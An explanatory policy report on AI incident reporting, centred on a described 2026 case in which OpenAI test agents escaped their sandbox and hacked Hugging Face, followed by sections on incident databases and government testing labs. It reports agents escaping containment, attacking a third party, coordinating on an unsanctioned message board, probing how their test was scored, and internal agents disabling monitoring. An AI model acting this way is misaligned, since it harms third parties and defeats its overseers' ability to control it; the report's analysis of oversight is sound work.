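When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, no US federal AI law required the company to report the breach or disclose that the agent's model existed. Until January 2025, a federal order required developers to disclose their largest models. California has since passed a law on AI incidents, which took effect in January 2026 and was first seriously tested that July.

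### The federal duty that lapsed

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the model performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. It would have required quarterly reports, which would also have covered training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

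Supporters argued that the armed forces would come to depend on such models, so the government needed to know how reliable they were and whether a rival could steal them. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation. Critics also objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act for wars and shortages, not for permanently supervising an industry in peacetime. This was a better objection than industry's complaint about the paperwork. Congress had never voted on the duty, so a new president could end it by signing an order.

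The federal duty covered models rather than incidents. If it had still applied in July 2026, officials would probably have known that OpenAI had an unreleased model with strong hacking skills. They would not necessarily have learned that it had escaped from a test, and a quarterly report covering July could not have arrived before the autumn. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Trump has since set out a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies were beginning to adopt by October.

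### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This threshold is the same as the old federal one and ten times the EU's. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

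Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report only has to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

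| Kind of critical safety incident | Definition in the law |
|---|---|
| Compromised weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Catastrophic harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" |
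| Deception | A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

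Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The EU's notification duty may miss these models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Late amendments made them confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

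Those protections now cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises how few people qualify. An engineer who maintains test servers might be the first to notice an escaped agent and still not be covered. That engineer could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, but it mainly protects people who report a suspected breach of some law, so an alarming event that breaks no law is harder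 to report safely.

The public sees almost none of this information, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report containing anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. So few companies train frontier models that it may be difficult to describe an incident in any detail without identifying the developer.

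Outsiders can more easily check whether developers meet the law's publication requirements. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. OpenAI may have broken the law as a result, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group could make this accusation because anyone can see that a public document is missing, while nobody outside the state government can tell whether a confidential report is.

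According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of the law would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law requires none. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers. A company with a frontier model and less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the act if it fails to.

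Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, so in principle the state could learn of an attack from the victim rather than the developer. However, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safety filters to get an accurate result. Agents running on the models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

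Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July that did not name OpenAI as the source. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says it did not realise it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says the attack lasted about two and a half days and alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks.

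METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. METR made its own judgement but relied on OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning, so a government would have needed the company's cooperation, or a power to demand the records, to do the same work.

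Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is fairly clear under three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident. The definitions of compromised weights and loss of control both require a death or an injury, and there are no reports of either. OpenAI certainly lost control of its models, but without a death or an injury, that does not meet the loss-of-control definition.

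The attack also fell far short of catastrophic harm. The models' behaviour fits two parts of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and had evaded their developer's control, but the damage was too small to meet the definition. OpenAI's later review of its records, at a little over $500,000 a day, would have to run for about five years to reach the $1 billion threshold for property damage, and the cost of a review probably does not count as property damage anyway.

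The definition covering deception is the only one that requires no actual harm, and it is less certain whether the attack meets it. The agents plainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but it is harder to say whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI, because a model can get through a barrier without misleading the people who built it. Hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors would count as deception, and using an unsanctioned message board might. A model breaking out of a test and attacking a third party is also reasonable evidence of increased catastrophic risk, though the developer is the first to judge whether the increase is "material".

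The law's exclusion for tests appears only in its definition of deception and covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI could still reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report, but a cautious company might have filed a report anyway.

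An episode that OpenAI disclosed in October fits the definition better. The company had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, no exclusion for evaluations would apply, and whether it met the definition would depend on how much it increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because the reports are confidential.

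There is a good argument for a narrow definition. Developers test models to provoke bad behaviour, so a duty to report every instance would overwhelm officials with paperwork and might discourage rigorous testing, as Kolt and colleagues warned about disclosure duties in general. But a law can exempt ordinary test failures and still cover attacks on other companies. California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader definition in an earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, but Pho reports that he thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

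A broader definition would have made little difference to what the state knew about the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the 15 days had started on 16 July, the report would have been due on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. A broader definition would have mattered far more in cases that no victim noticed, such as the Medicare breach, which OpenAI did not report until at least four weeks after finding it.

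California's first annual report on incidents could therefore show zero incidents, just as the state's first inventory of its own high-risk systems showed zero systems, even though hundreds of AI agents attacked a company in the year it covers. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but nobody has a duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which does not cover the attack.

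### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to Constantin, it was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen safeguards against models bypassing internal security. It defined those incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

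This would fix the most obvious gap. The definition has no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so it would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" would bring in some near misses. It would probably also cover the Medicare breach, if unpublished statistics count as confidential. The monitoring duty is just as important, because it would make developers look for such incidents. But the definition covers only attacks on third parties. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The definition would not cover that kind of incident, even though such an incident may be the best warning of a later attack on someone else.

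OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), pointed out that large companies can absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their competitors can. OpenAI said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The concern about cost is fair for a small developer just above the threshold, but lawmakers could exempt rivals with less than $500 million in revenue by limiting the monitoring duty to large developers, as they did with the internal-use summaries.

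The request left lawmakers hardly any time to draft and debate an amendment, because their session ended within two weeks (Fitzgerald, 2026, *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed. Agencies can make rules only within their existing powers, so changing the definitions in SB 53 would still require a new statute.

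### The Attorney General's lawsuit

The state had no incident report, so it used its general powers of investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and commercial arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

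The complaint's title page cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other lets the state act against public nuisances, which have long included hazards such as pollution. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He also argues that the company endangered the public by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Neither law sets a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, so the state does not have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident.

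The complaint contains one figure that no compulsory report had revealed. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". This partly answers KQED's question in July about how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. But the figure covers only one company, and it is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control or a list of the incidents. Some of them may have ended inside OpenAI's own network. The number of organisations that OpenAI has warned doesn't show how many incidents there were, because a single incident can affect several organisations.

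Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg". If his account is right, OpenAI gave a total but not the records behind it, even under subpoena.

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief" and has yet to prove them. Some of the complaint's wording is also stronger than the public evidence. It refers to unauthorised access to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, but the Medicare portal, which may be one of the databases it means, held aggregate figures rather than patients' records.

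OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The company also cited a detailed technical report, an independent report, stronger safeguards and notices to the organisations affected. OpenAI has published more about its failures than the law required, but it chose what to publish, and its dispute with Bonta is about the incidents it has not described.

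The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from them and repay money that people lost. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court might count far more violations, such as one for each customer who saw a misleading promise. The state could learn the most about AI before any judgment, because a lawsuit lets each side demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. But this could take years, and a settlement might keep much of the material private.

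### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's SB 53, and they amended it in early 2026. It now applies to large frontier developers on much the same terms as SB 53, but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Under that deadline, counting from 16 July, a report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement.

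But the amended act borrows most of its definitions from SB 53, so the attack probably would not have qualified as a reportable incident in New York either, whatever the deadline.

New York's more useful addition may be a new office that will oversee the law from within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Companies covered by the law must file statements identifying themselves and their owners, so the office will have a list of large developers. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such list and waits for reports to arrive. New York's officials could check which developers had never reported an incident and ask how they looked for one.

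## Databases of AI incidents built from news reports

Developers' incident reports to California are confidential, and New York's law does not require such reports to be published, so people outside government have to rely mainly on journalists to learn how AI has failed. Three projects collect their stories: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and AIAAIC, a repository of "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". These collections can include failures that no company reported, because journalists do not need a company's permission to write about it.

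### How the three collections work

Members of the public send news articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project launched in 2020, and its editors decide whether each describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as any event in which an AI system played a part and which allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they do not investigate whether the allegation is true.

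AIID counts a near harm as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A dangerously moving robot qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The rule excludes cases where safety features worked as intended, so the database can't show how often those features are needed.

The editors attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' notices to the existing entry for the same event. A disinformation campaign may have one entry for the whole operation and others for notable episodes. An entry can therefore represent one victim or thousands. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal has one entry, although *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, acknowledges that each family's experience could count as a separate incident.

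AIM is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated events. It classifies each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Entries can concern minor problems, such as one from May 2026 about an AI restoration of the film *A City of Sadness* that changed characters' faces and the number of their fingers.

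To merge duplicates, AIM's software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model checks whether any describes the same event. But the software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Lawsuits and official inquiries often come months later, so some incidents probably have several entries. The OECD does not verify the news stories.

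AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can suggest an incident or controversy for its database, and AIAAIC reviews each suggestion against its own criteria. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks particularly for cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash.

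The sizes of AIID and AIM below come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The AIAAIC figure comes from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024).

| Collection | Size | Money and labour |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents (2026) | Donations, volunteers' submissions, and sponsorship that it is seeking from compliance firms |
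| AIM | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | The OECD, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| AIAAIC | More than 1,500 incidents and issues (2024) | Volunteers, with some data reserved for premium members |

AIID had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 but runs on a tight budget, according to its founder (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*). Sponsors would get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". Companies that sell compliance services benefit when AI looks risky, so a government that relies on AIID should want to know what input sponsors would have.

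AIID also depends on what a fairly small group of people happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. Most had come across an article and sent it in, though some searched systematically.

### How consistently people classify incidents

Two people can read the same article and classify the incident differently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

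kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters for rare labels. If two people each apply a label to a random 10% of incidents, they will agree on about 82% of incidents, mostly because neither applies it. If they actually agreed on 91%, kappa would be only 0.5.

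For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted the responses to AI incidents into 32 subcategories and reached a kappa of 0.76, which is fairly good. By a stricter measure, both annotators chose 66% of the labels that at least one of them chose. A language model agreed with each annotator more closely than they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.88. That suggests software can do this work about as consistently as people, but it doesn't prove that the labels they agree on are correct.

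*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) tested agreement on a random sample of 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. One would expect this, because news stories usually describe the victim in more detail than the software.

Abercrombie and colleagues collected over 1,000 annotations of 39 AIAAIC incidents in nine rounds and used the disagreements to revise their categories. Paeth and colleagues found that revising definitions and examples reduced differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because people's cultural and personal experience affects how they annotate.

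Researchers also disagree about what belongs in a database. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects that AIAAIC lists smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI, since no AI application caused it. That would be a good objection to an AIID entry, but AIAAIC deliberately includes controversies relating to AI. The same study doubts whether a copyright lawsuit over the training of OpenAI's models fits the OECD's definition of an incident. Yet that definition covers the development of AI as well as its use, and includes breaches of intellectual property law. Counts of AI incidents in the same year could therefore differ widely depending on the definition used, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

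### Missing details

The databases usually record who was involved. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that AIID listed the deployer as unknown in 23 incidents, about 4% of the total at the time.

Technical details are much scarcer. According to the critical-infrastructure study, the databases lack version numbers, so a regulator can't tell whether the product now on sale has the same fault. Paeth and colleagues report that when AIID had more than 750 incidents, annotators had classified 214 of them in detail by harm and 188 by technical cause. A search by cause would therefore have missed at least three quarters of the incidents.

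Even a completed field may contain little useful information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. A classification based on public information attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", but an engineer could not fix the chatbot with that information. Compulsory reports could include activity logs and a proper investigation of the cause, but Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to remain missing under any system. A company may not have kept adequate logs, or somebody may have destroyed them.

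### Overlap between the databases

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID and AIM for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. For 2025, AIM returned 77 matching entries and AIID returned 12. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained from AIM and six from AIID.

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found a similar gap in the raw numbers. AIM listed 600 American incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024. Ledford could not filter AIID by workers, so he or she searched all 721 of its incidents with seven keywords, read the results and kept 57. The two totals are not comparable, because AIM had marked 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats and Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. Finding the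 real overlap would require matching individual cases by hand.

### The bias towards famous companies and visible harms

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass through to reach a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If 70% of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, only about 12% would enter the database.

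Some incidents are far more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can go viral in hours. A credit-scoring program that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be reported, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

The totals reflect this. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that 424 of AIAAIC's incidents, or 47%, came from the United States. China, with about four times the population and a large AI industry, had 53. In AIID, six companies (Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise) accounted for about a quarter of the incidents.

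A company may have many recorded incidents because it gets a lot of publicity, because its products are heavily used or because they are unsafe, and the count alone can't separate these causes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US registrants except Alphabet, Google's parent. According to the study, incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. But ChatGPT also had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, and with that many users even a very safe product would have produced many failures.

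A rising total is also hard to interpret. Incidents in AIM rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). AI may have become more dangerous, more people may have used it, or editors may have become more interested in it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and describes how media attention moves between them. This cautious wording is appropriate because a theme can lose attention while the harm it concerns grows.

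### Estimating the number of missing incidents

Epidemiologists estimate how many cases their records have missed with a method called capture–recapture, which compares two incomplete lists. Suppose database A has 400 incidents, database B has 300, and 60 are in both. All the numbers in this example are invented. B has found 60 of A's 400 incidents, or 15%. If B is equally good at finding the incidents that A missed, its 300 incidents are 15% of the total, which is therefore

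400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000.

Together the databases contain 640 different incidents, so they have missed 1,360.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. Two databases that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose that 10,000 incidents happened but only 2,000 reached the news, and that A and B independently pick up 20% and 15% of those 2,000. A again has 400 incidents, B has 300, and they share 60 (3% of the 2,000). The formula gives 2,000 as before, but this is the number of incidents that reached the news, a fifth of the true total. If the databases had drawn their 400 and 300 incidents independently from all 10,000, they would have shared only about 12.

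The estimate may be too low even for incidents in the news, because famous cases are likely to be in both databases. Missed matches and duplicate entries would inflate it. For example, if a researcher recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 3,000. Both AIID and AIM would need to be cleaned up before anyone applied the formula to them, and the result would still be an estimate of reported incidents only.

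A second list that did not depend on journalists would give a better estimate. Hospital records, insurance claims or court cases could provide one, though each has its own biases. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM. If it labels them by source, researchers could compare them with the news entries.

### What the news cannot show

The search for self-harm cases gives some idea of how much can go unreported. The two databases contained a handful of individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that American users had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They based this on estimates of the number of American chatbot users and on figures from OpenAI. The company had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs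 of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models responded well in difficult cases.

Most of those conversations will not have led to an injury, and the estimate relies on OpenAI's own figures and assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But it shows a trend that news stories could not. By this estimate, relevant conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, and the number that went wrong grew even though their share fell from around 60% to a third.

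Near misses rarely become news, because nobody is hurt and nobody sues. AIID accepts them, and its guide gives the example of a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who is using a cloned voice. But an editor won't hear about such a case unless the employee or customer tells somebody.

Journalists also see little of what happens inside AI companies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of AIID's incidents as happening before deployment. This is partly because AIID's rules normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, and probably also because journalists lack access. The press could report the Medicare portal breach only after OpenAI had told the Australian government and the Prime Minister had announced it.

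Some victims never learn that AI was involved, so they have no reason to call a reporter, and a better reporting form would not help them. The same problem limits complaints about hiring software in New York.

### Proposals for state-run systems

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make incident reporting consistent and interoperable worldwide, so that reports from different countries can be compared (OECD, *AI Incidents*). AIM, the OECD's incident monitor, already uses some of the framework's fields, such as industry and affected stakeholders. The OECD is also developing a process for open submissions, which could bring in cases that journalists missed, but it cannot oblige companies to submit anything.

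In the United States, the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wants a national database with compulsory and voluntary reports. Caroline Jeanmaire, who directs its American work, told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report the most serious events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has also proposed a hybrid scheme.

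The compulsory part would apply to many companies besides frontier developers, the only ones California's SB 53 covers. But judging by Jeanmaire's examples, it might not have covered the Medicare breach or the attack on Hugging Face, since neither killed anyone or clearly disrupted critical infrastructure. Much would therefore depend on whether companies reported such incidents voluntarily.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary hub for reporting AI incidents, which would initially use the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards. One of its models is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes in confidence. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, receives the reports and removes identifying details, so people who nearly caused an accident can describe it without revealing their identity to the regulator. A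 similar system for AI could attract reports from engineers whose employers would prefer not to disclose incidents.

Confidential reports help reveal new kinds of failure but are a poor way to count failures. If reports doubled, failures might have doubled, or engineers might have grown to trust the reporting system. Aviation also has compulsory accident investigations and good records of how much aircraft fly. Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. An American AI database would need similar figures on use, which companies don't have to supply for most AI products.

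### The objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned in the same article that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and produce information of little use. He would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. His position is fairly close to the Future Society's plan, which makes reporting compulsory only for the gravest events. Deciding who must report is harder. A frontier developer can afford a reporting team, but a small clinic that uses an AI scheduling tool may not know which model the tool runs on. Lawmakers could put most of the duty on providers and ask deployers to send the provider a short notice.

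Thierer also fears that reports would invite lawsuits. Jeanmaire replies that a good system would reduce a company's legal risk, because a company that took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements could show a court that it had acted reasonably. But a company that read about a known fault and didn't fix it would have strengthened the plaintiff's case. Lawmakers could follow the safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues suggested and stop plaintiffs from using the report itself, while letting them prove the same facts from other evidence.

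Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, argues from experience in cybersecurity that problems tend to become public eventually, but that until then only the attackers know about them. His company may gain from greater attention to AI harms, but the argument is sound for security flaws, which other attackers can exploit while customers remain unaware. It is weaker for a lending program whose bias may stay hidden indefinitely.

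McGregor argues that without good government statistics, the public will blame the whole industry for the failures of its least responsible member. This argument should appeal to careful companies, but those with the worst records have the opposite interest, so a purely voluntary database would probably contain few of their incidents. Officials could find some of the missing incidents by checking AIID and AIM for severe events and asking the companies involved why they had not filed a report.

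## Government laboratories that test AI models

A government can test a model to find out what it can do before it harms anyone, whereas incident databases collect failures that have already happened. Britain and the United States each have a laboratory that runs such tests, but neither laboratory can make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

In a capability test, officials choose an ability that worries them, such as breaking into a company's network, and build a task with a clear measure of success. They give the model tools, let it work alone and repeat the task several times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence, since the model might have succeeded with clearer instructions or more time.

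### Two laboratories without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's science department, according to its summary of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It is not a regulator and tests unreleased models because developers agree to let it.

The American laboratory, a small unit of the Commerce Department, recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That budget would last less than three weeks at the rate OpenAI was paying in the autumn to search its own records for rogue agents.

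CAISI also relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Under President Biden, leading AI companies volunteered to share details of their models with it, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. The federal reporting rule that might have added a legal duty to these agreements lapsed in January 2025.

The center lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now fills in as director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

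Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics worry that the center might then alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. If the center published its results again, outsiders could at least compare them with the British institute's.

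### Released models

Anyone can test a model that is on sale. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed only this kind of testing. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Unpublished questions make a score more trustworthy, because a model's training data may include the answers to published ones.

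Testing a model through an ordinary account doesn't show everything it can do. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and any government could have bought access to it. But its safeguards would have refused many requests for help with hacking, so a low score on a hacking test might have reflected the refusals rather than a lack of skill. The British institute later tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help when a model is closed.

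### Open-weight models

A government can download an open-weight model and test it on its own computers for as long as it likes. The developer has no say in the method or in what the government publishes, and may not know about the test.

*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which the American center published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so a sceptic might want an independent test. Anyone with enough computing power can run one on an open-weight model.

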